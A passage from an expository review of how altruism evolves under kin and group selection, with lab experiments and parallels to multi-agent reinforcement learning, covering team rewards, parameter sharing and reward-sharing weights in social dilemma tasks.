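A rough argument explains the ratio. Because splits are rare, one type takes over each group before the next split. A lone altruist's descendants must therefore first take over their own group of *n* members, where altruists have a disadvantage of *c*. They must then take over the population of *m* groups, where an altruistic group has an advantage of *b* − *c*. Altruism does better than chance if *m*(*b* − *c*) exceeds *nc*, which is the same inequality.

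| Maximum group size (*n*) | Number of groups (*m*) | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 20 | 6 |

Here, "favours" means only that a single altruist in a selfish population is more likely to take over eventually than a mutant with no effect on payoffs. In 100 groups of 20, that neutral mutant takes over once in 2,000 attempts, so even an altruist that selection favours will nearly always die out. The formula requires weak selection, many large groups, rare splits and almost no migration. Migration raises the threshold by the migration rate divided by the probability that a full group splits. If the two are equal, the threshold in the table's first row rises from 1.2 to 2.2.

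Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a distinct process and challenged kin selection theorists to derive the same result. Lehmann and colleagues derived it exactly. They pointed out that groups in the model become uniform before they compete, so relatedness within them is 1, as it is among clones. They called the mechanism "clearly kin selection" because members of a group share more recent ancestors than members of the population at large. Van Veelen's objection to such equivalences doesn't apply here, because payoffs in the model are additive.

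Lehmann and colleagues then analysed a life cycle in which all adults breed at once and die. The threshold became 1 + *n*/*m* + *M*, where *M* is 2*n* times the migration rate. If each group has 20 members and 5% of them migrate each generation, an average of one per group, *M* is 2. The benefit must then be more than three times the cost, even if there are thousands of groups. Results like this led many biologists to conclude that a modest amount of migration would prevent altruism from evolving.

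Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, found that the conclusion depends on the game. In their version of the public goods game, the same group plays many rounds. Altruists contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if enough members contributed in the previous one. Selfish members never contribute. An altruist in a mostly selfish group gives up after one round and loses little. By chance, though, the descendants of one altruist sometimes come to fill much of a group, where they keep contributing for life. For a benefit three times the cost, their equation for large groups and weak selection gives these limits:

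| Average number of rounds | Relatedness needed | Migrants per group per generation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 6.4 |

The first row is ordinary Hamilton's rule, and it agrees with Lehmann and colleagues' result. In the other rows the contributors are still altruists, because any one of them would do better by never contributing. They can tolerate migration because they stop contributing when too few others join in, which requires no memory of who did what. Only the first row would apply to agents that contribute unconditionally.

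### When neighbours compete with one another

In the "viscous" populations where Hamilton expected helping to be most common, neighbouring relatives may also compete for the same food and nest sites. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, calculated how this competition balances against the benefit of helping relatives.

In the asexual version of his model, *n* females breed on each patch of land. An altruist pays *c* and produces a benefit *b*, which all the females on the patch share equally, including the altruist. Each daughter stays on the patch with probability *s* or moves to a distant one. The daughters on each patch then compete for its *n* breeding places. If *R* is a female's relatedness to a random daughter born on her patch, her own included, the altruist's inclusive fitness changes by

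−*c* + *bR* − *s*²(*b* − *c*)*R*

The first two terms are Hamilton's rule. The third accounts for the daughters who lose a breeding place because the patch has produced *b* − *c* more competitors. One factor of *s* is the chance that an extra daughter stays to compete, and the other is the chance that the daughter she displaces was also born on the patch.

In groups of ten with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, as before, *R* is about 0.37 if 90% of daughters stay. The first two terms add up to +0.85, which would favour altruism on their own, but the third is −1.20, so the total is −0.35. If every daughter leaves, the total is −0.5, the same as for the randomly mixed groups. Selection acts against altruism in both cases, and Taylor proved that the amount of movement never changes whether altruism is favoured. Staying at home raises both relatedness and competition, and the condition always reduces to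 *b*/*n* > *c*. The helper's own share of the benefit must exceed her cost, which makes the behaviour mutual benefit rather than altruism.

The result depends on when the helping happens. Suppose two mothers on a patch have ten daughters each, and the daughters help one another just before they disperse. The benefit must still be more than twice the cost, but 20 individuals now share it. An act with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 meets this condition, although the helper gets back only 0.15. The extra offspring will mostly compete with strangers elsewhere. Queller (1994), in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations*, made the general point that Hamilton's rule still works if relatedness is measured against the local competitors rather than the whole population.

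Competition between whole groups can avoid the problem, and Lehmann and colleagues gave this as the reason helping evolves in Traulsen and Nowak's model. When a group splits in that model, the group it replaces could be anywhere, so altruists rarely displace their relatives. In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) arranged groups in a ring, let neighbours exchange members, and compared a version where a copy of a successful group replaced an adjacent group with one where it could replace any group. With more than three groups, local replacement always required a higher ratio of benefit to cost for cooperation to evolve, because highly cooperative groups tended to have similarly cooperative neighbours and so often replaced them. The difference was substantial at intermediate migration rates and vanished when migration was close to zero or close to complete.

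Local competition can sometimes help cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) also placed groups in a ring, but had each group play a prisoner's dilemma against its neighbours. A cooperative group helped its neighbours to its own detriment, and cooperators were at a disadvantage both within groups and between them. Cooperation still survived when selection between groups was strong enough relative to selection within them. It did better when groups replaced one another based on local comparisons than when selection picked out the best or worst group in the whole ring. Clustering can help cooperators here because cooperative neighbours are a source of help as well as stronger competitors, whereas in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model they are only stronger competitors.

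### How much group competition is enough

Daniel Cooney and colleagues have studied whether sufficiently strong competition between groups can cancel the incentive to defect. Their main model has infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. Defectors outreproduce cooperators within every group, but groups with a higher average payoff copy themselves more often and replace randomly chosen groups. The parameter λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them. Cooney and Mori (2021), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, define it as the relative rate at which groups copy themselves, multiplied by how much payoff affects a group's copying and divided by how much it affects an individual's reproduction. Doubling how often groups copy themselves therefore has the same effect as doubling how much their payoffs count.

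Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, show that cooperation survives only if λ exceeds

λ* = θ × (a defector's advantage in a group of cooperators) / (an all-cooperator group's advantage over an all-defector group)

The factor θ measures how scarce nearly all-cooperative groups are at the start. It is 1 if every mixture is equally common and higher if such groups are rarer. Their starting frequency has a permanent effect because the model has no mutation or chance founding to create new ones.

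In the game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a defector among cooperators gains 1 and an all-cooperator group gains 2 per member, so λ* is 0.5 when θ is 1. Above the threshold, the long-run average payoff is 2 − 1/λ:

| Strength of group competition (λ) | Long-run average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 |

The average approaches 2, the payoff when everyone cooperates, but never reaches it. For a finite number of groups, Cooney and colleagues derive another threshold, which becomes *b*/*c* > 1 + (*n* − 1)/(*m* − 2) in this game if selection is equally strong at both levels. When there are many groups and each is large, this is nearly identical to Traulsen and Nowak's condition.

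Group competition can achieve less in some games. Suppose that two cooperators who meet get in each other's way, so that the bonus *d* from the earlier example is −1.5. A group then does best when two thirds of its members cooperate, which gives an average payoff of 0.67, against 0.5 if everyone cooperates. Cooney (2019), in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, found that group competition of any strength fails to produce the best mixture in games like this. As λ grows without limit, the population settles on groups with the same payoff as all-cooperator groups. In the example, only one third of the members of those groups cooperate, half the ideal share. Cooney and colleagues call this the "shadow of lower-level selection". Between copyings, groups in the model can only lose cooperators, so groups with the ideal mixture keep moving away from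 it, and only more cooperative groups can replace them.

Mixtures like this occur in real organisms. Some yeast cells secrete an enzyme that breaks sucrose into sugars that any nearby cell can eat, while others eat the sugars without secreting the enzyme. In an experiment described in The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*, populations with both types grew faster than populations of producers alone. A 2026 modeling paper, *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, finds cases in which cooperators cannot survive in the long run without cheaters. Zero defection is therefore the wrong target in some tasks, though a population can have too many defectors even when its groups compete intensely.

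More demanding altruism can also leave everyone worse off. Cooney and colleagues analysed a game in which cooperators choose how much effort to make. More effort is better for the group, up to a point, but also increases the gain from defecting. Suppose the ideal effort for the group is 5, defectors make none, and λ and θ are both 1. If cooperators make an effort of 5, they disappear and the average payoff falls to zero. The best effort level at this strength of competition is 2.5, which allows cooperators to persist and achieve half the best possible payoff.

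Assortment lowers the amount of group competition required. If λ and θ are equal, *b*/*c* must exceed 2 when members of a group meet at random, but only 1.67 when they meet their own type an extra 20% of the time. Without group competition, the same assortment would require a ratio of 5. Cooney and colleagues find a similar effect when an individual's reproductive success depends partly on its partner's payoff. A weight of one half on the partner's payoff, relative to the individual's own, lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.25. But some structures that help within a single group, such as limiting members to very few neighbours, can raise the threshold when groups compete strongly.

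### Beetles, hens and bacteria

Laboratory experiments have tested whether selection on groups changes real organisms, whereas the models show what could happen for given costs and benefits. Michael Wade's *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) used flour beetles, which eat one another's eggs and pupae. Wade started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment, he founded the next set of populations with batches of 16 beetles from the largest populations, and in another, he took them from the smallest. In a comparison treatment, each population founded its own successor, so selection acted only within populations.

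Over nine rounds, the comparison populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50. The populations that Wade selected for large size at times exceeded them by more than 200%, so group selection quickly counteracted a steep decline. It is less clear that altruism evolved, because Wade selected on the number of adults and did not measure what a beetle lost by contributing to that number. A beetle that refrains from eating eggs gives up a meal, which benefits others, but a population can also grow larger because its members lay more eggs or develop faster.

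William Muir's *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) applied the idea to laying hens, which often peck their cagemates to death. Muir housed daughters of the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and fourth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Annual egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. However, a more peaceful hen may also avoid injury herself, in which case her restraint benefits both her and her cagemates. To show altruism, Muir would have needed to find that aggressive hens did better than peaceful ones in the same cage.

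Both experiments also fit inclusive fitness theory. Muir's cages contained sisters and half-sisters, and each of Wade's new populations descended from a single parent population. By Lehmann and colleagues' reasoning, the experimenters increased the success of families whose members harmed one another less.

The clearest evidence about altruism comes from bacteria. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, engineered two strains of *E. coli*. Producers released a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in every cell around them, and non-producers benefited without making it. The researchers grew groups with different starting mixtures of the two strains and exposed them to an antibiotic. Non-producers outgrew producers in every group, which shows that making the molecule slowed growth. But groups with more producers grew so much more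 that the producers' share of the bacteria across all groups increased.

Altruism in the strict sense spread in this experiment but didn't arise there, because the researchers had built both strains. They first created differences between groups by choosing the mixtures, then showed that founding groups with very few randomly drawn cells could also create them. An inclusive fitness theorist would describe those small foundings as a source of relatedness. A group founded by *N* randomly drawn cells starts with a whole-group relatedness of 1/*N*, which is 1 for a single founder, 0.5 for two and 0.01 for a hundred.

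## Why rewarding a group differs from selecting a group

Muir's hens became more peaceful through group selection. He bred from the families whose cages did well, so no hen had to change her behaviour. Under a team reward, the same agents stay in the group and change how they act.

*Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) used the same group scores for both selection and reward. Four agents gathered food on a grid, and the researchers scored them by their average, highest or lowest harvest. In the evolutionary experiments, which ran for 50,000 generations with a population of 100, a higher score gave an agent more offspring. In the learning experiments, the agents received the score as their reward for Q-learning. The researchers point out that inheritance matters only in the evolutionary version, since learning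 agents do not replicate.

The difference is easiest to see in the selfish members of a successful group. In the example with two groups of ten, the two selfish members of the mostly altruistic group left 14 offspring each, more than anyone else. AI agents in their position, trained on a team reward, would learn to help instead, because each act of help takes 1 from the helper and produces 5, adding 4 to the group's total.

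Team reward also works when groups are alike. If two groups had five altruists each, selection between them couldn't favour altruism, and altruism would decline. Team reward would still favour helping in both groups, or in a single group without rivals. It therefore doesn't depend on the conditions that decided the outcome in models of group selection, such as few founders and little migration. But in a large team, each agent can learn little about its own contribution from the shared reward.

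### The gradient for helping

Suppose that in the game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, one player helps with probability *p* and its partner helps with probability *q*. The player's expected base payoff is

*bq* − *cp*

Policy-gradient methods estimate the *gradient*, the rate at which expected training reward changes as the policy changes, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises the reward. Under individual reward, the gradient for helping is −*c*, because *p* has no effect on the partner's help. Raising *p* by 0.1 lowers the player's expected reward by 0.1, whatever the partner does.

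Under team reward, both players train on the sum of their payoffs:

(*bq* − *cp*) + (*bp* − *cq*) = (*b* − *c*)(*p* + *q*)

The gradient for helping is now *b* − *c*, or 2. Using the average instead of the sum halves the gradient without changing its direction. With a sharing weight *w*, the gradient is *wb* − *c*, so training favours helping if *wb* > *c*. This condition is Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of *r*, and here it requires *w* to be above one third.

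Under team reward, both players receive the same number:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 4 | 2 |
| **Player does not help** | 2 | 0 |

Helping adds 2 to the reward in either column, so no member can gain by defecting. The rewards used in training therefore don't form a prisoner's dilemma, even though the base payoffs still do.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed a large population of learners rewarded individually. They found that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff in the same round by *c*, however partners are matched. When agents always switch partners or always keep the same one, the average dynamics lead to pure defection from any starting mixture. Agents in the model cannot retaliate, because each one's policy is a single probability of cooperating.

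Language models follow the same pattern. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two models divide ten coins each round. One player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, and the roles vary at random. The players exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each. By claiming nothing instead, the player who values coins at 1 gives up 5 in value and can let its partner gain 50.

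Models trained on individual reward told each other truthfully who valued the coins more, and then both claimed everything. They averaged 27.5 per round, while models trained on the sum of rewards averaged 49.9, just below the maximum of 50.

### Whether team-rewarded helping is altruism

If altruism is defined by base payoff, the player who leaves the coins to its partner is an altruist, because it gives up a payoff of 5 and the partner gains 50. Its training reward rises, but biologists call a worker ant an altruist even though her help spreads copies of her genes.

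The argument against calling it altruism is that the ant gives up offspring, which matter directly to natural selection, whereas a team-rewarded agent gives up base payoff, which affects learning only as part of the team's total. Measured in training reward, helping benefits both the helper and its teammates. On this view, the agents' helping is not altruism, because the designer has turned the dilemma into a task with a common goal.

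Each answer is correct for the quantity it is based on. Training reward predicts whether agents will keep helping as training continues, but base payoff matters again once someone selects agents by their individual earnings. For example, a company might keep whichever negotiating agent brings in the most money.

### Copies that share the same weights

Designers often run every agent on one neural network, which is called *parameter sharing*. The agents then resemble clones, and under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping between clones whenever the recipient's gain, *b*, exceeds the helper's loss, *c*. If two copies both help with probability *p*, each earns (*b* − *c*)*p* on average, so an update that changes both copies together favours helping.

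Standard policy-gradient training with individual reward still pushes the other way. Suppose each copy helps half the time, choosing at random and independently of the other. Its partner then helps half the time whatever the copy does, so the copy earns an average of 0.5 when it helps and 1.5 when it doesn't. The algorithm credits each copy's action with that copy's own payoff, and because not helping earned 1 more, it lowers *p* for both. By this estimate, cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.4 should gain each copy 0.1, but each copy actually loses 0.2 because its partner also helps less often.

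Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) proved the general result in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*. When agents share a network and train on individual reward, the average update is the same as if the algorithm picked one agent at random and improved its reward while all the others kept the old policy. They showed that in some games such updates lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Their proof needs a measure of "skill" that rises whenever an agent finds a profitable change. In the game with *b* and *c*, that measure can be how often the agent defects.

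Researchers sometimes want this. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) uses one network for all players and redefines the gradient to measure the effect of each player's own deviation.

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (*Best Response Shaping*, 2024) used the other gradient, which credits one copy's payoff to the actions of both copies. They proved that in symmetric games this is equivalent to letting the copies share rewards. In the game here, this gradient pushes towards helping, in the direction of *b* − *c*. They added this update to a method that trains an agent against an opponent who responds as selfishly as possible. Without the update, their agents did not cooperate with copies of themselves.

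Piche and colleagues' experiment shows that the distinction matters in practice. Each language model trained by playing against itself, so the two players had identical weights. Individual reward still made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games the researchers tried.

Even in a very large population, changing one agent differs from changing all of them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with two roads. One always costs a driver 1, and the other costs the fraction of drivers who use it. No single driver can lower their cost by leaving the second road, so everyone takes it, at a cost of 1 each. A planner who sets one policy for all drivers would send half of them down each road, for an average cost of 0.75.

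### What would make copies act like kin

If all agents share one network, partners are no more alike than any other two agents, and selection has no differences to act on.

In an evolutionary search over clones, groups do differ in how helpful their members are. Suppose one candidate network helps with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6. If each plays with copies of itself, they earn 1.0 and 1.2, and the search keeps the more helpful one. If they play each other, the more helpful one earns 0.9 and the other earns 1.3, so a search based on base payoff keeps the less helpful one. In some of their evolutionary experiments, Schossau and colleagues had candidates play with copies of themselves by cloning each one to fill a group of four.

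In parameter-shared learning, copies differ only in their random choices of action, which are normally independent. If the copies always made the same random choice, they would either help together and each receive 2, or not help and each receive 0, so even individual reward would favour helping. If their choices were the same a fraction *r* of the time and otherwise independent, helping would earn *rb* − *c* more than not helping. Hamilton's rule therefore applies to learners too, but *r* has to measure the correlation between copies in the variations that the algorithm compares, and identical weights alone do not create that correlation.

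Choosing partners can also produce assortment among learners. Russell and colleagues studied a rule under which two players stay together only if both cooperated. In an episode of two rounds, the total advantage of cooperating is

*b* × (variance of cooperation rates in the population) − 2*c*

If all agents have the same cooperation rate, the variance is zero, and learning favours defection. If their rates differ, a cooperator is more likely to keep a partner who cooperates often. Cooperation rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed one quarter, and with two rounds *b* must be more than eight times *c*. Longer episodes relax this requirement. However, cooperation that spreads this way raises the cooperator's own payoff over the episode, so it is mutual benefit rather than altruism.

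An agent that can reason might also infer what its copy will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. An "embedded" agent includes its own policy in its model of the world, so it can use the fact that similar agents behave similarly. If it expects its copy to make the same choice, it compares a payoff of 2 if both help with 0 if neither does, and helps for purely selfish reasons.

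*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in single-round games without communication, after telling them that the other players were running the same model. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome, most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. These scores are weak evidence that the models reasoned about playing against copies of themselves, because a model that tends to cooperate with anyone would also score above zero. Piche and colleagues' language models had this tendency in the repeated prisoner's dilemma before reward training removed it.

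### Learning as selection among actions

Reward and selection have a precise mathematical connection, which can make them seem more alike than they are. Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that a simple kind of learning can follow the *replicator equation*, a standard model of evolution in which a type spreads at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average. Here, the competing types are the actions available to a single learner.

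Their result covers a rule called Cross learning, which requires rewards between 0 and 1. When an agent takes an action and receives reward *u*, that action's probability moves a fraction *αu* of the way towards 1, where *α* is a small step size. The probabilities of the other actions shrink in proportion. Every action therefore becomes more likely just after the agent takes it, but actions with higher rewards gain more.

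Let *H* be the average reward when the agent helps and *N* the average when it does not. The agent helps with probability *p*, and *p* then rises by *αH*(1 − *p*) on average. Otherwise *p* falls by *αNp* on average. Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives

average change in *p* = *αp*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *N*)

Apart from the step size, this is the replicator equation for two types, with *p* as the share of helpers. Adding 1 to every payoff in the example game and dividing by 4 puts the rewards in the required range and makes *H* − *N* equal to −0.25. With *α* = 0.01, the probability of helping falls from 50% to 10% in about 880 rounds. In a biological population, the same curve would describe helpers leaving fewer offspring, but here it describes a single agent learning to help less often.

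Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same parallel for policy gradients, and describe each learner as a population of imaginary agents, each of which always plays one action. The match is looser here because the replicator form applies to the network's parameters rather than to the probabilities. In Russell and colleagues' equation for the probability of cooperating, *p*, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is squared. When *p* is 1%, it changes at 4% of its speed at 50% under the replicator equation, but at only 0.16% under a policy gradient. A team of agents that almost always defect may therefore show no improvement for a long time after switching to team reward, even though the gradient favours helping.

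Börgers and Sarin's result holds for very small steps over a fixed, finite stretch of time, so it doesn't determine where a learner will eventually settle. Larger steps can produce quite different behaviour. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, simulated five Q-learners in a public goods game. Each contribution took 1 from the contributor's payoff and added 0.9 to every member's, so contributing always left the contributor 0.1 worse off. Yet with fast learning and little weight on future rewards, agents contributed 85% of the time. Altruistic behaviour can therefore come from imprecise learning, even when no reward favours it.

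Random exploration can also sustain some helping. Garrido-Merchán describes a form of Q-learning in which exploration acts like mutation, and a "temperature" sets how much the agent explores. At a constant temperature of 0.5, an agent in the example game would still help about 12% of the time under individual reward. Cross learning has no such mutation, and *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a policy stops changing once an action's probability reaches 0 or 1.

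In evolutionary terms, team reward makes the group's payoff the fitness of each agent's actions. Each agent's actions then compete with one another, not with the actions of a rival group. Evolution among the agents would add a second level of selection. Mintz and Fu let agents die and successful ones reproduce while all of them kept learning, and they describe this as a form of multilevel selection. The two levels can conflict, for example if agents learn from team reward but reproduce according to base payoff.

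| Biological term | Closest training term | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a type in a population | Probability of an action in one agent's policy | The agent changes its behaviour, and no agent dies or multiplies. |
| Fitness | Training reward | The designer chooses the reward, which may differ from what the agent earns in the task. |
| Mutation | Exploration | An agent can try an action once and drop it, while offspring inherit a mutation. |
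| Relatedness (*r*) | Sharing weight (*w*) | *r* depends on who interacts with whom, while a designer can set any *w*, even between unlike agents. |
| Clones | Agents that share weights | The match holds if a search changes all copies together, but fails if the algorithm credits each copy only with its own payoff. |
| Assortment | Choosing partners | Cooperation may repay the cooperator within the episode, which makes it mutual benefit. |
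| Within-group selection | Individual reward | Both work against helping, but individual reward changes the helpers instead of replacing them. |
| Between-group selection | Team reward | Team reward needs no differences or competition between groups. Copying the members of successful teams is a closer match. |

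## How much of the others' reward an agent must receive

In the two-player game, training favours helping once the sharing weight *w* exceeds *c*/*b*, the same threshold that Hamilton's rule sets for *r*. The payoffs of a small game give *c*/*b* directly, but the rules of Cleanup do not, so researchers have trained agents at different weights to see where cooperation starts.

### Thresholds in larger groups

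In the public goods game, contributing a token costs the player 1 − *k*/*n* and gives each of the other *n* − 1 players *k*/*n*, so training favours contributing if

*w* × (*n* − 1)*k*/*n* > 1 − *k*/*n*

which simplifies to

*w* > (*n* − *k*) / (*k*(*n* − 1))

The threshold is again the actor's loss divided by the others' total gain. With five players and *k* = 2, it is 0.375. As the group grows, the threshold rises toward 1/*k*, here 0.5, because the contributor gets back a smaller share of its own token.

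Group size therefore matters little when *w* measures sharing. It seems to matter far more in terms of *s*, the proportion of its own reward that an agent keeps under reward exchange. The same threshold then becomes *s* < *k*/*n*:

| Players (*n*) | Multiplier (*k*) | *w* must exceed | *s* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.444 | 0.20 |
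| 100 | 2 | 0.495 | 0.02 |

In a group of 100, each agent has to give away 98% of what it earns. It also receives a share of what the other 99 earn, but a token earned by another agent still adds only about half as much to its reward as a token it earns itself.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines the *self-interest level* of a game as the value of *s* below which cooperating is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains an agent 1 and cooperating gives its partner 3, the level is 3/4. If three people play and the benefit of 3 is split between the other two, the level drops to 3/5. Both levels correspond to *w* = 1/3, so agents in the three-player game do not have to value one another more.

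In a second three-player game, the players form a circle, and each player's cooperation gives 3 to the next player only. Equal sharing again requires each player to keep no more than 3/5 of its reward. But if each player shares only with the player who can help it, each can keep 3/4, because no reward goes to a player who cannot affect the one sharing.

Willis and colleagues treat sharing as a contract in which self-interested agents actually transfer payoffs. Under such a contract, helping can be each agent's best choice and still leave it with less than a partner who doesn't help. Suppose both players in the game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 keep 70% of their payoffs and give the rest to each other. If both help, each ends up with 2. If only one helps, the defector ends up with 1.8 and the helper with 0.2. The defector earns less than it would have by helping, but a procedure that copied the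 higher earner in each pair would still copy the defector.

### Rewards based on artificial genes

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, base the sharing weight on artificial genes. Each agent has a genotype, a list of genes that each come in two variants. The similarity *h* of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match, so agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 have an *h* of 0.75. When two agents play, each trains on its own payoff plus *h* times the other's. The genes affect only this reward, and the agents cannot see them.

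The first experiment used one agent for each of the 64 possible six-gene genotypes. At every step, each agent played a prisoner's dilemma against every agent, including itself. It could tell its opponents apart and learned a separate response to each, using a form of Q-learning that counted only the immediate reward. The researchers kept *c* at 1 and varied *b*.

Agents learned to help an opponent when *h* was greater than *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. With *b* = 2.5, for example, the threshold is 0.4, so an agent should help the 41 opponents that share at least three of its genes and refuse the other 22. The results were the same whether the agents started as defectors, cooperators or a mixture. Under individual reward, all the agents defected.

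The agreement with Hamilton's rule is not surprising, because the researchers put *h* into the reward where the rule has *r*. The agents still had to find the threshold by trial and error, separately for each opponent, and they did. But *h* is the share of genes two agents have in common, while Hamilton's *r*, or relatedness, measures similarity beyond what chance would produce. Two agents picked at random from this population share about half their genes, so their *h* is about 0.5 even though they are unrelated by Hamilton's measure. Selection would not favour any costly help between them, but the reward favours it whenever *b* is more than about twice *c*. An opponent that shares five of six genes has an *h* of 0.83 but a relatedness of only about 0.67.

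The second experiment tested limited dispersal, Hamilton's idea that animals that stay near their birthplace can help relatives without recognizing them. It again used 64 agents, now divided into eight communities of eight. All agents in a community had the same three-gene genotype. Agents could not tell their partners apart, so each had to learn a single response to all of them. They had nine partners on average, and the researchers varied how often partners came from other communities. More agents cooperated when *b* was large relative to *c* and when fewer partners came from other communities.

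The average similarity between partners explains this pattern. If a link between two agents from different communities is a tenth as likely as a link between two from the same community, the average *h* is about 0.75, and helping everyone is worthwhile once *b* is about 1.3 times *c*. If all links are equally likely, the average is about 0.49, and *b* must be about twice *c*. Some agents cooperated even under individual reward. Helping could not have raised their immediate reward, so imprecise learning is the most likely cause, as in Mintz and Fu's public goods simulations.

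Both experiments first appeared in *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2022), and in both versions the genotypes were fixed. No agent died or left copies, so the researchers could not observe whether selfish variants would invade. They propose a later experiment with births, deaths and mutations, in which a parent passes a quarter of its health and resources to its offspring. Mutations in that experiment would change which agents count as relatives, but the designers' fixed reward formula would still determine how much weight relatives' rewards receive. To test whether selfish agents would invade, the researchers would have to let mutations reduce that weight.

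### Returns at different sharing weights

A prisoner's dilemma has one kind of help, with one cost and one benefit. Guo and colleagues tried different sharing weights in nine more complicated tasks. These are the average returns for five of them:

| Task | *w* = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
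| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |

In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when one agent gives them to another. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together. In Coins, two agents are each assigned a coin colour, and an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour causes that agent a loss.

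For each task, the researchers identified the lowest weight *w* that produced at least 95% of the best return. It was 0.25 in Coop Mining, 0.5 in Cleanup and Coins, and 0.75 in two versions of Harvest that divide the apples between separate rooms. Gift Refinement and the open version of Harvest required full sharing. The need for full sharing is clearer in Gift Refinement, where lowering *w* from 1 to 0.75 cut the return by about a third. In the open version of Harvest, the same change cut the return by only 6%, which is within the variation between runs.

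In several tasks, the return rises over a range of weights instead of jumping at a single threshold. One likely reason is that these tasks offer many ways to help, which differ in how much the agent gives up and how much the others gain. An agent that leaves the last apple in a patch gives up one apple and saves the whole patch, which is worthwhile even at a low *w*. An agent that leaves one apple of many gives up just as much but helps the others much less. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, a public goods game in which the multiplier is higher for the first part of each contribution. With five players and multipliers of 3 and 2, agents contribute the first part once *w* exceeds 0.167 and the rest only once it exceeds 0.375.

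Cleanup is unusual because its return peaks at *w* = 0.5 and is 45% lower under team reward. Guo and colleagues found that agents still cleaned about 110 water tiles under team reward, compared with 107 at the best weight and 9 under individual reward. They suggest that full sharing makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions produced the reward.

### Starting from selfish agents

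A weight that leads untrained agents to cooperate may not be enough for agents that have already learned to be selfish. Willis and colleagues tested this harder case in their 2025 experiments. They first trained agents on individual reward, beginning with one agent and adding others until there were seven, each with its own network. In Harvest, groups of two to four left enough apples to grow back, but groups of five to seven stripped the map. The researchers then raised the sharing weight in steps and trained the same agents for another 9,000 episodes at each one. These are the groups' average total rewards at the weights close to the threshold, over five runs:

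| Sharing weight (*w*) | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harvest** | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| **Cleanup** | | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

The threshold here is the lowest weight whose result was not statistically worse than the best. In Harvest, it lies between 0.33 and 0.4. At 0.33 the runs differed widely, probably because some groups had recovered and others had not, and at 0.4 every group had recovered. In Cleanup, the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.5, but the evidence is weaker because the reward rises gradually and there were only five runs.

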